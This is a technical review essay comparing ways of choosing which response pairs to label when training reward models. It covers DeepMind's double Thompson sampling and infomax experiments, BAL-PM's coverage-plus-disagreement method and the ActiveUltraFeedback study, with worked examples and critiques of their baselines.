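In each round, the system drew 32 prompts at random from a data set of requests for help. Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each, and a selection rule chose two of them for the rater to compare. The heads then trained on the new labels and any others among the latest 3,200. The team compared four ways of choosing the two responses:

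- Random choice takes two different responses that the language model happens to produce.
- Boltzmann exploration uses a reward model with a single head and favors responses with high predicted rewards.
- Maximal variance, which the team calls infomax, is the rule based on disagreement that Gleave and Irving had tested.
- Double Thompson sampling picks one head at random and takes the response that it scores highest. It then draws heads until one of them has a different favorite, and takes that response as the second. After 30 failed tries, it takes a random response instead.

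To measure progress, the team used each reward model to choose the best of 100 new responses from Gemini Nano. The simulated rater compared this choice with a single ordinary response, on 2,048 prompts outside the training set.

Double Thompson sampling gave the best results. It needed about 3,000 labels to reach the level that random choice reached with 30,000. The proportional saving seemed to grow with the amount of data, although the team calls the plots inconclusive on this. Maximal variance did very well in the early rounds but later fell far short of double Thompson sampling.

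The later difference is easiest to see with four responses and two heads:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1's rewards | 3 | 2 | −2 | −5 |
| Head 2's rewards | 2 | 3 | −5 | −2 |

One head gives A a 0.73 probability of beating B, and the other gives it 0.27. Their probabilities that C beats D are 0.95 and 0.05. Maximal variance selects C and D, although both heads score them low and the result of comparing them can't change which response is best. Double Thompson sampling compares A with B, because each is the response that one of the heads scores highest.

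The study's main evidence that uncertainty helped is that double Thompson sampling outperformed Boltzmann exploration. Boltzmann exploration did best when it chose almost entirely from the highest-scoring responses. A mistake can then persist, because a response that the model wrongly scores low rarely gets another label. In one example, the simulated rater preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time, but Boltzmann exploration still favored the second after 40,000 labels. Double Thompson sampling also ranked the pair wrongly at times, but its uncertainty range always included the correct order, and its prediction recovered.

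The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Boltzmann exploration used one head and double Thompson sampling used ten. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging can improve best-of-n even when disagreement is uninformative. Random choice with the same ten heads would be the cleanest baseline.

Performance eventually leveled off under all four rules. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the reward model. Keeping only the latest 3,200 labels may have contributed too. Adding heads beyond about ten helped little.

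### Testing uncertainty with several labels at once

To check the uncertainty estimates separately from the selection rules, the team scored joint predictions, which assign a probability to a whole set of labels. Osband and colleagues explain the idea with a drawing that a classifier labels as a rabbit or a duck with probability 0.5 each. If the drawing is ambiguous, one person's answer doesn't help predict the next person's, but if everyone sees the same animal and the classifier hasn't learned which, the first answer determines all the others. Predictions about one label at a time can't distinguish these cases.

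Suppose that two heads give a response probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 of winning, while another reward model has one head that predicts 0.5. Both reward models have an average prediction of 0.5, so a single label costs each of them 1 bit of log loss. Now suppose that ten people compare the same pair and nine of them prefer the first response. The single head gave this sequence of labels a probability of 1/1,024, a loss of 10 bits. The pair of heads gave it

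(0.9⁹ × 0.1 + 0.1⁹ × 0.9) / 2 ≈ 0.019

which is a loss of only 5.7 bits. If the ten people split evenly, the single head still loses 10 bits, but the two heads lose 17.4. Joint loss therefore rewards disagreement that reflects ignorance and punishes disagreement on pairs that are close to a tie.

Two preference pairs drawn at random usually have little to do with each other, so a joint prediction about them reveals little. To compute its measure, dyadic joint loss, the team instead draws two pairs and samples repeatedly from those two. After 40,000 labels, the ten heads and the single head had similar losses on individual labels, but the ten heads had a much lower joint loss.

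This is direct evidence that the heads' disagreement contained information. But the comparison is with a model that can't produce any disagreement, and the team calls the test a sanity check. The test doesn't show that random priors beat ordinary heads or a finetune ensemble. It also doesn't measure rank correlation with error, as Gleave and Irving did, so the two results can't be compared directly.

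Joint predictions do matter for decisions. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), another DeepMind paper, gives the example of a row of slot machines. All but one pay out half the time, and the last pays either every time or never, with equal probability. Every machine has the same predicted payout of 0.5, yet only the last is worth testing, because one try reveals what it will always do. In the paper's simulated tasks, networks with better joint predictions tended to make better decisions.

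### The 2026 experiment at larger scale

In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers applied the approach to a Gemma language model with about 9 billion parameters. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, describes the experiment's contribution as keeping reward learning, language-model training and the choice of comparisons all online. The system updates the reward model and the language model as each batch of labels arrives, so the rater always compares responses from the current language model.

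The reward model has a main head, which gives the point estimate, and 100 additional pairs of small networks. One network in each pair is a fixed random prior with two hidden layers of 256 units, and the other is a trained network with two hidden layers of 1,024. For the member numbered z, the reward is

reward of member z = point estimate + prior network z + trained network z

Each round has four steps:

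1. The language model writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt.
2. The 100 members predict a preference probability for every pair, and the system selects the pair with the largest variance.
3. A simulated rater based on Gemini 1.5 Pro chooses between the two responses.
4. The system updates the reward model and then the language model.

Labels change the backbone only through the point estimate, because the backbone is frozen when the 100 trained networks learn. These networks and their priors add well under 5% to the number of parameters, so estimating uncertainty this way takes little compute compared with an ensemble of full models.

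This design may have a drawback when the backbone changes. Each prior network is a fixed function of the embedding, so when the embeddings change, the random part of each member's reward changes too. The trained part may then no longer correct for the random part, and some disagreement could reappear on pairs that the members had already learned.

The method chooses pairs with the same maximal variance rule that underperformed in 2024. The rule's main weakness is that it uses labels on poor responses. That may matter less here because the candidates come from a language model that improves during training.

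### How much of the saving came from uncertainty?

The system needed fewer than 20,000 labels to reach a win rate that took offline training more than 200,000. Offline training collects all its labels before fitting the reward model and optimizing the language model. The tenfold reduction in labels therefore comes from both choosing pairs better and learning online.

Isolating the effect of choosing pairs by variance requires a comparison with plain online training, which didn't use uncertainty to select pairs. According to The Weekly Salt, plain online training and a version that updated the models periodically both improved on offline training but did not close the gap. So the remaining advantage is real in this simulator, but smaller than tenfold. For example, if plain online training needed 60,000 labels to reach the same win rate, online learning would account for a factor of 3.3 and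 the remaining changes for a factor of 3.

Even that remaining advantage may not be entirely due to uncertainty. The other methods used a linear head for the point estimate, while the variance-based system used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. A better head could have improved the rewards regardless of which pairs the rater saw. Averaging the ensemble can't explain the gain, though, because the language model learned from the point estimate alone.

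The online methods also needed a fix for training collapses that had affected earlier systems. The researchers added a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to each signal that trained the language model. The nudge is unrelated to uncertainty, but without it training might have collapsed before the benefits of online learning could be measured.

Some of the value of choosing by variance may come from avoiding near-duplicates. The paper shows which pairs the system would choose with its initial parameters. For a prompt asking whether a comment was negative or positive, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral". The second comparison is more useful, but the system hadn't yet learned from any choices in the experiment. Its disagreement came from random networks applied to the backbone's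 embeddings.

For linear prior networks whose random weights each have variance s², the variance of the margin between two responses is

s² × (squared distance between their embeddings)

So at the start, maximal variance behaves much like a rule that picks the two most dissimilar responses. The labels begin to influence its choices only as training proceeds. Comparing it with a rule based on distance alone could show how much the later changes in disagreement contribute, but neither the 2024 comparison nor the 2026 one included such a rule.

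### The thousandfold projection

The researchers also project that their method would need only 1 million labels to match offline training on 1 billion. To get this figure, they fit the same formula to each method's win rate w after n labels:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where a and b are constants for each method, and b controls how quickly the remaining losses to the baseline disappear. The projected saving grows in proportion to n raised to the power of (the new method's b / offline training's b) − 1. To rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, the new method's b must be about 2.2 times as large as offline training's. If it were 1.5 times as large, a tenfold saving at 20,000 labels would become only about 70-fold at a million.

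The projection for offline training also extends to about 5,000 times the 200,000 labels in the main comparison. The formula has every method approaching a 100% win rate, whereas performance in the 2024 experiment leveled off. The Weekly Salt is right to treat the tenfold result as much better supported than the thousandfold one.

### Why the earlier tests found so little

The DeepMind results show that ensemble members with a shared backbone can disagree usefully. They are compatible with Gleave and Irving's finding that disagreement was a weak guide to error, because the DeepMind experiments differ from theirs in several ways that favor active selection.

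Simulated labels are the most obvious difference, but noise alone probably doesn't explain it. In the 2024 experiment, the simulated rater gave the same answer twice on only about 62% of pairs. By this measure, its labels were noisier than those for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, where pairs of researchers agreed 73% of the time. Gleave and Irving also used simulated labels in their oracle experiment, but found a correlation of only 0.36.

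The kind of noise may matter more. The simulated rater follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the reward models' training assumes. A human rater who hurries, or whose standards change over the day, would violate that assumption. The rater and the reward models also came from the same company's model families, so they may share biases that are scored as correct in these experiments.

The DeepMind systems also had many more pairs to choose from. Gleave and Irving's system selected 1 comparison out of 16. The 2024 system chose from the 4,950 possible pairs of 100 responses, and the 2026 system chose from 120 pairs. Even a poor signal can help when the pool is large. At a correlation of 0.36, choosing from 16 candidates would reach only about the 68th percentile for error. Under the same bell-curve assumption, choosing from 120 independent candidates would reach about the 75th, and from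 4,950 about the 83rd. The real figures would be lower because pairs that share a response aren't independent.

Choosing pairs at random is also a weaker baseline when the responses are freshly generated, because two samples from one language model often have nearly the same content. A label on a random pair can therefore be wasted, as in Clarke's test with duplicated clips.

The studies also measured success differently. Gleave and Irving tested how well the reward model predicted preferences on a fixed set of summaries. The DeepMind researchers tested whether it led to better responses, so a reward model could do well by ranking the best candidates correctly, even if it ranked the rest badly. Double Thompson sampling is designed to find the best candidates, and would have less of an advantage if every pair in a test set counted equally.

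Both DeepMind experiments drew their prompts at random and used disagreement only to choose between responses to the same prompt. Finding the topics that a reward model has learned little about is harder, because disagreement must be comparable across prompts that differ in subject, length and difficulty. The 2026 researchers list choosing prompts as future work.

They also propose modeling uncertainty deeper in the reward model, which might expose errors that all 100 members inherit from the backbone.

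## Combining disagreement with coverage of the prompts

Disagreement among ensemble members doesn't reveal an error they all share. A developer can still look for such errors by labeling prompts unlike those people have already labeled, since all the members are more likely to be wrong there. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) combines this idea with disagreement in a method called BAL-PM. The method needed 33% fewer labels than choosing prompts at random on the Reddit summaries where Gleave and Irving had found no gain.

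Disagreement alone failed again, though. Melo and colleagues did no better on those summaries when they chose pairs by BALD, the mutual information score, than when they chose them at random.

### Two reasons for the failure

One reason Melo and colleagues give is that approximate Bayesian inference is biased in deep networks, especially language models. A few trained heads only crudely approximate the full distribution of plausible weights, so the spread of their predictions can already be misleading before a selection rule uses it. The paper doesn't measure this bias, but it could take the form of errors the heads share because they use the same backbone.

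The other reason is that BALD scores each label separately, as if the model will retrain before choosing the next. In practice, labels are collected in batches, which here contained 320 comparisons each. The Reddit pool has about 92,000 comparisons of summaries but only about 14,000 distinct posts, or between six and seven per post. If the heads disagree about one comparison, they will often disagree about others on the same post. BALD then puts them all in the batch, even if one label would have settled most of them. Only about 70% of the prompts in its batches were distinct, and some posts appeared more than ten times in its first batch.

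Scoring the whole batch together would avoid this, but an exact score would have to account for the 2³²⁰ possible outcomes of 320 yes-or-no labels. Melo and colleagues consider even the greedy approximations to require too much computation.

Redundancy explains BALD's failure here better than it explains Gleave and Irving's result. They chose each comparison from only 16 random candidates. Filling a batch of 320 this way requires 5,120 candidates, about one for every three posts, so a single post is very unlikely to appear ten times.

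### The objective

BAL-PM runs the frozen backbone once over every prompt and response and stores the embeddings. An ensemble of ordinary heads, with hidden layers of 2,048 and 256 units and no random prior networks, takes the embeddings as input. The mutual information of the heads' predictions is the epistemic score U. The system then selects the pair with the highest value of

score = U(x, y1, y2) + β × H(labeled prompts plus x)

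where H is the entropy of the labeled prompts' embeddings. Here entropy measures how widely the prompts spread out, so a prompt from an unexplored region raises it most. The constant β sets the weight of coverage relative to disagreement.

Entropy depends on how densely the prompts are packed, which the distances between neighbors can indicate. The standard Kozachenko-Leonenko estimate for N prompts is

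H ≈ (d/N) × (sum of log D(i)) + log v + ψ(N) − ψ(k)

where D(i) is twice the distance from prompt i to its k-th nearest neighbor, d is the dimension of the space and v is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in it. The digamma function ψ is close to a logarithm for large numbers.

This works badly at the start, when the few labeled prompts are so far apart that their distances reveal little about local density. Melo and colleagues therefore measure D(x) among all the prompts, labeled or not, and count the labeled ones within D(x)/2 of x. Call that count n(x). Dropping the terms that are the same for every candidate leaves

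e(x) = log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1)/d

The first term favors isolated prompts, and the second penalizes prompts with labeled neighbors. While the system fills a batch, U stays fixed and only the counts need updating, which takes very little computation.

Melo and colleagues tuned the constants on validation data and chose k = 13, β = 0.01 and d = 1. The choice of d is surprising because the embeddings have thousands of dimensions, but with d = 4,096, the largest value they tried, labeled neighbors would hardly affect the score. Setting d to 1 makes e(x) more a tuned bonus for neighborhoods without labels than an estimate of entropy. At these settings, the first labeled neighbor lowers a prompt's score by 0.01, the second by 0.005 and the third by 0.0033.

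### One selection step

Suppose embeddings are positions on a line and people have labeled one prompt, at position 0. The pool contains four more prompts, P, Q, R and S, each with one pair of responses. Let k = 2, d = 1 and β = 0.01.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Distance to second-nearest prompt, D/2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Labeled prompts within that distance, n | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
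| Coverage term, e | 0.27 | 0.96 | 3.35 | 3.57 |
| Disagreement, U | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| Score, U + 0.01e | 0.073 | 0.070 | **0.083** | 0.081 |
| Score after choosing R | **0.073** | 0.070 | – | 0.071 |

For P, for example, D is 2 and n is 1, so e = log 2 − ψ(2) = 0.69 − 0.42 = 0.27. BALD would fill a batch of two with P and Q, which are next to each other and close to the labeled prompt. BAL-PM chooses R first. S had the second-highest score, but its neighbor R is now in the batch, so its score falls from 0.081 to 0.071 and BAL-PM chooses P instead.

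### Label savings

Melo and colleagues used the same human comparisons as Gleave and Irving, with the same training, validation and test sets. They started with 320 labels and added 320 in each of 75 rounds, training the heads from scratch every time. They measured success by the average log-likelihood of the test labels, which is the preference loss with its sign reversed. Unlike accuracy, it is higher when a model gives a probability of 0.9 rather than 0.6 to the response that readers prefer.

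With a 7-billion-parameter backbone, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random choice on Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on news summaries, although all the training labels came from Reddit. BALD also beat random choice on the news summaries, but BAL-PM overtook it as labels accumulated.

BAL-PM also did better than SoftmaxBALD, SoftRankBALD and PowerBALD. These variants draw pairs at random, with probabilities that rise with the BALD score or its rank, so a batch doesn't consist only of the highest-scoring pairs. A batch can still include several comparisons from one post, because the sampling doesn't depend on how similar the prompts are.

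After 24,000 labels, BAL-PM matched a reward model that had trained on all 92,858. If the 33% saving holds at that point, random selection would need about 36,000 labels to do the same, and the other 57,000 would add almost nothing. When the learning curve is that flat, a small improvement in prediction counts as a large saving in labels. Melo and colleagues didn't test whether the better reward models led to better summaries. They found a strong correlation between log-likelihood and best-of-n win rate, but in a simulation far simpler than a real assistant, where prompts and responses were single numbers.

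### How much comes from disagreement?

Measuring coverage doesn't require an ensemble, so the ensemble's value depends on what disagreement adds to coverage. Without the coverage term, BAL-PM is essentially BALD, and the whole gain on Reddit summaries disappears. BAL-PM also performs worse without the disagreement term, on both Reddit and news summaries. Melo and colleagues present these comparisons as learning curves and don't state how many labels coverage alone would save.

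On Reddit, BAL-PM needed about 20% fewer labels when it measured coverage with an entropy estimate that uses the whole pool instead of the standard one. It needs 67 labels for every 100 that random choice needs, so with the standard estimate it would need about 84. Roughly half of the saving therefore depends on using the whole pool to estimate entropy. On news summaries, the two estimates did equally well.

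The result most favorable to the ensemble comes from replacing mutual information with total predictive entropy while keeping the coverage term. This version did much worse, as expected, because preference labels are noisy. But total entropy also varies more than mutual information. It falls by about 0.08 in natural-log units when the predicted probability moves from 0.5 to 0.7, which is eight times the penalty for a first labeled neighbor. Unless Melo and colleagues retuned β, the replacement also reduced the influence of the coverage term.

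The tuned settings suggest that coverage may have influenced the choice of pairs more than disagreement did. SoftmaxBALD picks a pair with probability proportional to exp(c × U), and the best value of c was 10,000, the highest in the search. At that value, a difference of 0.01 in U would make one pair e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as another, making the method effectively the same as BALD. Typical differences were therefore probably much smaller than 0.01, as expected from ordinary heads on a frozen backbone. If so, a single labeled neighbor affected a pair's chance of selection more than most differences in disagreement did.

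Disagreement could still matter in such a system. The coverage term depends only on the prompt, so it can't choose between several pairs of summaries of the same post. The ensemble has to make that choice, as it did in the DeepMind experiments. Melo and colleagues also found that performance held up when β changed by a factor of ten, but suffered noticeably when it changed by a factor of a hundred. Both terms therefore seem necessary, though it is unclear how much each contributes.

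A simpler baseline that would help settle this is to take one random comparison from every post before taking a second from any, which requires neither an ensemble nor embeddings. If all posts had equally many comparisons, 14,000 random labels would cover only about two thirds of the posts, while this rule would cover them all. Melo and colleagues tested several other baselines, including Monte Carlo dropout and the backbone's uncertainty about the text, but not this one. Some of BAL-PM's advantage may come from avoiding repeated posts, in which case the advantage would shrink in a pool with one comparison per post.

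Coverage of prompts also can't reveal errors that the models share on ordinary prompts, such as overrating lists. The method can also waste labels on nonsensical prompts, which Melo and colleagues warn could get high coverage scores if the backbone scatters them across its feature space.

### Larger backbones

The savings on Reddit hardly changed with larger backbones. Melo and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3 at 70 billion parameters and Mixtral at about 140 billion, both compressed to 4 bits per weight. The reward models predicted preferences much better, but BAL-PM still saved between 31% and 33% of the labels, and BALD still did no better than random choice.

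They conclude that backbone size isn't the main cause of BALD's failure. This extends Gleave and Irving's negative result well beyond 1.3 billion parameters, though for frozen backbones rather than fully fine-tuned ones. The steady savings also fit the idea that BAL-PM gains by avoiding repeated posts, because identical posts have the same embedding in any backbone.

### Later tests of coverage

No independent group seems to have repeated the BAL-PM experiment. In the closest test, *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compared eight selection rules on the frozen embeddings of three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts were about helpfulness and harmlessness, and another reward model supplied the labels.

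The best rules came from the classical statistics of experimental design and used a single reward model. Let z be the difference between the embeddings of a pair's two responses, taken just before the last layer, and p the predicted preference probability. The rule, called D-optimality, looks for the batch that maximizes

determinant of the sum of p(1 − p) × zzᵀ

Suppose there are two dimensions and every p is 0.5. If two pairs both have z = (1, 0), the determinant is zero, because neither pair provides information about the second direction. If the pairs have z = (1, 0) and z = (0, 1), the determinant is 0.0625. It falls to about 0.012 if the model already predicts 0.95 for one of them. The rule therefore favors pairs that cover different directions and whose outcomes the model can't already predict.

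The determinant still reflects epistemic uncertainty because, for a linear last layer, it measures how precisely the labels would determine the weights. The developer can therefore calculate the uncertainty without training several models. D-optimality and a version that also accounts for earlier labels outperformed both BatchBALD, which scores the mutual information of a whole batch, and a determinant rule that ignores the predictions. Shen and colleagues didn't test BAL-PM. Their results support its combination of coverage and uncertainty but weaken the case for using an ensemble to estimate the uncertainty.

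Choosing prompts for coverage while ignoring the model's predictions can do harm. In *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025), simple classifiers tested on Yelp reviews ended up 10 to 18 percentage points less accurate with the coverage rule CoreSet than with random choice. Those classifiers weren't reward models, and CoreSet measures coverage differently from BAL-PM, but the result shows that spreading labels out can't be assumed to help.

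The negative result from Oh and colleagues doesn't contradict BAL-PM, since they name diversity-based and hybrid rules as work still to be done.

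## Choosing response pairs by uncertainty alone

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) labels exactly one pair of responses for every prompt, so the selection rules it compares differ only in which two responses they pick. InfoMax, the rule that selects for uncertainty and ignores quality, was no better than random choice at producing training data for a reward model, and worse than random at producing data for training an assistant.

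The ensemble's uncertainty estimates may have been poor, as they were in Gleave and Irving's oracle experiment, or uncertain pairs may not make good training data even when the estimates are good. Melikidze and colleagues give the second explanation, but their experiments don't rule out the first.

### Thirty models and one label per prompt

The main experiment used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set. The system works through them in rounds of 64:

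1. Thirty open-weight language models, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each answer every prompt.
2. An ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen backbone scores the responses. The heads' average is the predicted reward r, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty σ.
3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 responses.
4. A judge, the 235-billion-parameter language model Qwen 3, decides which of the two is better.
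5. The heads train again on the labels gathered so far.

The judge scores each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and prefers the response with the higher average. Its choices matched UltraFeedback's existing labels 76.7% of the time.

The heads form a small epistemic neural network like the one in DeepMind's 2024 experiment. A penalty keeps each head near its random starting weights and weakens as training continues. The backbone is more unusual because it is already a reward model, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. *RewardUQ* reports that this series was trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

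The benchmark scores come from separate models, not from this ensemble. Once a rule had chosen all its pairs, the team trained two new models on them, both starting from the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. One was a reward model, which they tested on RewardBench 2. The other was an assistant, which they fine-tuned with direct preference optimization (DPO) and tested on math, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat.

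### The rules as formulas

Each response j gets an upper and a lower bound on its reward:

high(j) = r_j + βσ_j and low(j) = r_j − βσ_j

where β is 1 or 2. These give the most and least favorable probabilities that j beats another response k:

U(j, k) = sigmoid(high(j) − low(k))

L(j, k) = sigmoid(low(j) − high(k))

Three of the rules come from earlier work on choosing between options by comparing them in pairs:

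- InfoMax takes the pair with the largest U(j, k) − L(j, k).
- Double Thompson sampling works as in DeepMind's 2024 experiment, except that each draw is a random reward for every response, uniform between its bounds, instead of a randomly chosen head.
- MaxMinLCB takes the j with the largest value of min over k of L(j, k), then the k that gives this minimum.

Melikidze and colleagues add two rules that seek a large difference in quality:

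- DRTS, or double reversed Thompson sampling, takes the highest response from one set of draws and the lowest from another.
- DeltaUCB takes the pair with the largest U(j, k).

Here are five responses to one prompt, with β = 1:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward r | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −2.5 |
| Uncertainty σ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Lower bound | 2.7 | 2.4 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −2.7 |
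| Upper bound | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | −2.3 |

InfoMax picks C and D because the probability that C beats D could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.96. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB pick A and B, the only contenders for best response. DRTS pairs E with A or B, and DeltaUCB pairs E with A. DeltaUCB would make the same choice here if every σ were zero.

InfoMax is also biased toward pairs with similar predicted rewards. If β(σ_j + σ_k) is 1, then U − L is 0.46 when the two predicted rewards are equal, 0.22 when they differ by 2 and 0.04 when they differ by 4.

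### Results against random choice

The team also tested MaxMin, which uses no ensemble. The judge scores all 30 responses, and MaxMin pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. The benchmark figures below are gains over the base model, and the last two columns give the judge's average scores for the responses in the chosen pairs.

| Rule | RewardBench 2 | Assistant benchmarks | Preferred response | Rejected response |
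|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.278 | +0.046 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| InfoMax | +0.297 | +0.016 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson | +0.224 | +0.023 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.230 | +0.016 | 4.86 | 4.68 |
| DRTS | +0.312 | +0.127 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.339 | +0.120 | 4.71 | 2.11 |
| MaxMin | +0.318 | +0.111 | 4.93 | 1.61 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as noise, which includes InfoMax's 0.019 lead over random choice. That threshold looks too low. When they trained a reward model on the same data with five seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.011, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.016.

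Tuning could account for most of InfoMax's lead. The team tried 12 settings for each rule that uses the ensemble and kept the ones with the best benchmark results. Random choice has no settings to tune. If all 12 settings were equally good and their results differed only because of training noise, the best would still score about 0.018 above the average. On three other sets of prompts, InfoMax beat random choice by 0.021 and 0.031 on two and trailed it by 0.054 on the third. Its average lead over all four sets is 0.004.

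DPO produced better assistants with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, than with 60,000 random pairs. Over five runs, DRTS averaged +0.114 and DeltaUCB +0.101, both more than twice the score of random choice.

Their advantage for reward models is less certain. The same repeated runs averaged +0.277 for DRTS and +0.282 for DeltaUCB on RewardBench 2, about the same as the single run of random choice. DeltaUCB's main result is five standard deviations above the average of its repeated runs, too large a gap to be chance. The repeated runs may have used the settings tuned for DPO, and if so, the gain on RewardBench 2 depends on tuning for that benchmark.

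Nearly all of DeltaUCB's lead over random choice comes from one of the six score categories on the *ActiveUltraFeedback* project page. That category, Focus, tests whether a reward model prefers on-topic answers. DeltaUCB gained 0.553 on Focus and random choice gained 0.209. Over the other five categories, DeltaUCB's average lead was 0.004.

### Is uncertainty the wrong goal?

For assistants, the judge's scores support the team's view. InfoMax paired mediocre responses with slightly worse ones, and MaxMinLCB paired excellent responses with other excellent ones, yet both had the same poor result, +0.016. Under both methods, the paired responses differed little in quality, by 0.51 points for InfoMax and 0.18 for MaxMinLCB, compared with 0.96 for random choice and 2.78 for DRTS.

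This fits the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that the difference between two responses matters more for fine-tuning than how good either one is. Selecting for the best response will keep pairing strong candidates, and selecting for uncertainty doesn't take the difference into account.

A test with smaller pools of models is more direct. The team kept DRTS and the ensemble but changed which models wrote the responses:

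| Models in the pool | Gain on assistant benchmarks |
|---|---|
| All 30 | +0.112 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 |
| 15 smallest | +0.073 |
| 15 largest | +0.017 |

With only large models, many responses were good but few differed widely in quality, and almost all of the gain disappeared. This may also help explain the negative result from Oh and colleagues. They also looked for large differences, but they drew all their candidates from a single model, so there may have been few to find.

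The hypothesis fits the results less well outside DPO. With SimPO, another way of fine-tuning on preference pairs, random choice reached +0.166 and DRTS +0.181, a difference about the size of the variation between seeds. With a third method, IPO, double Thompson sampling slightly outperformed random choice despite its narrow gaps. InfoMax did badly with all three methods; with IPO, the assistant's accuracy on grade-school math fell from 76% to almost zero.

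A wide gap is not enough to train a good reward model. One of the team's baselines always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumes the larger model's response is better. Its average gap was 1.63 points, well above that of random choice. Training on its pairs produced the best assistants with DPO (+0.137) but by far the worst reward models (+0.100). Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward models to a lack of diversity, which seems right, since a reward model could fit those labels by learning to tell the two Qwen models apart.

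*Active Reward Modeling*, a later version of the paper by Shen and colleagues, proposes a goal between the two extremes: pairs with moderate differences in reward. For a reward model with a single weight, the paper's D-optimality rule scores a pair in proportion to

p(1 − p) × m²

where m is the margin between the responses and p the predicted preference probability. The score is 0.06 at a margin of 0.5, peaks at 0.44 near a margin of 2.4, where p is 0.92, and is back down to 0.09 at a margin of 6. InfoMax's preference for ties would therefore be a handicap for training reward models too, even with perfect estimates of σ.

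Before training, a reward model predicts about 0.5 for every pair, so p(1 − p) is the same everywhere and the pairs whose responses differ most are the most informative. This favors DRTS and DeltaUCB early on, because the team trained its test models from scratch on the chosen pairs.

### Are the estimates poor?

The success of DRTS and DeltaUCB is weak evidence that σ is useful. Both rules could work well if the heads' average reward could tell good responses from bad ones and σ were meaningless. MaxMin pursues the same goal with no σ at all, and over the four sets of prompts it did slightly better than either of them:

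| Average over four prompt sets | RewardBench 2 | Assistant benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.283 | +0.043 |
| InfoMax | +0.287 | +0.016 |
| DRTS | +0.306 | +0.106 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.319 | +0.109 |
| MaxMin | +0.328 | +0.121 |

MaxMin needs the judge to score 30 responses per prompt instead of 2, so the ensemble saves a lot of judging. A single head might save just as much, and so might the backbone's original scores, which need no new labels, but the team tested neither.

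InfoMax's choices suggest that σ isn't pure noise. It picked responses from small, older models unusually often. If σ were random, InfoMax should have leaned toward large models, because it favors ties and most of those models' responses have similar, near-perfect scores. Melikidze and colleagues explain that small models are erratic, so the heads disagree more about their responses. With the UltraFeedback prompts, InfoMax also had the largest gains of any rule on factuality and safety, but with the Tulu 3 prompts it did worse than random choice on safety.

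Still, σ may not measure uncertainty about the preference, because the bounds combine the uncertainty of two separate rewards. Each head's rewards include an arbitrary constant, and differences in that constant can be mistaken for uncertainty about which response is better. If one head gives two responses the rewards 1 and 0 and another gives them 3 and 2, then with β = 1 the probability that the first response wins appears to range from 0.27 to 0.95, although it is 0.73 under both heads. The centering penalty in the training loss limits such shifts but does not eliminate them. The 2024 DeepMind experiment avoided the problem by using the variance of the predicted preference instead.

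The uncertainty estimates also come from the wrong model. The heads' disagreement depends on which pairs are hard to judge with a backbone trained on 26 million preference pairs, whereas the new reward model starts from Tulu 3 and has not been trained on any preference labels. A pair that is easy for the ensemble could be one the new model needs to learn from. In both Gleave and Irving's experiment and DeepMind's, the model that chose the pairs also learned from them.

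The appendices don't separate these possibilities. The team tried only 1 and 2 for β. Setting it to 0 would have removed σ from DRTS and DeltaUCB. Every run used 20 heads and the same backbone, and the team leaves smaller ensembles and backbones to future work.

For training reward models, DRTS worked best when the penalty that holds the heads near their different starting weights faded fastest. If the decay factor of 0.9 applies once per round, the penalty drops below 1% of its initial strength after 44 of about 950 rounds. This hints that DRTS doesn't rely on lasting disagreement between the heads, but the heads can stay different without the penalty, and the paper doesn't report how close the other settings came.

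### Shuffling the uncertainty

A simple test of the estimates would be to shuffle them among responses to the same prompt before the rule chooses. Each response would keep its predicted reward but receive another response's σ. This would break the link between σ and the individual response without changing the rule or the overall amount of uncertainty. If DRTS and DeltaUCB did just as well with shuffled values, their gains would not come from knowing which responses are uncertain. If InfoMax did worse, its σ must have contained useful information, even though the rule failed to beat random choice.

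To test whether better uncertainty estimates would let InfoMax beat random choice, which shuffling can't show, the team could replace σ with the ensemble's actual error on each response. They would treat the judge's scores, converted to the same scale as the rewards, as the truth. No real ensemble could estimate its errors that well, so if InfoMax still lost to random choice, its goal would be at fault. If it won, poor estimates would be a likely cause of the original failure, and adding noise to the true errors would show how accurate the estimates need to be. The new reward model should use the same backbone as the ensemble, so that the pairs are chosen by the uncertainty of the same kind of model that is trained on them.

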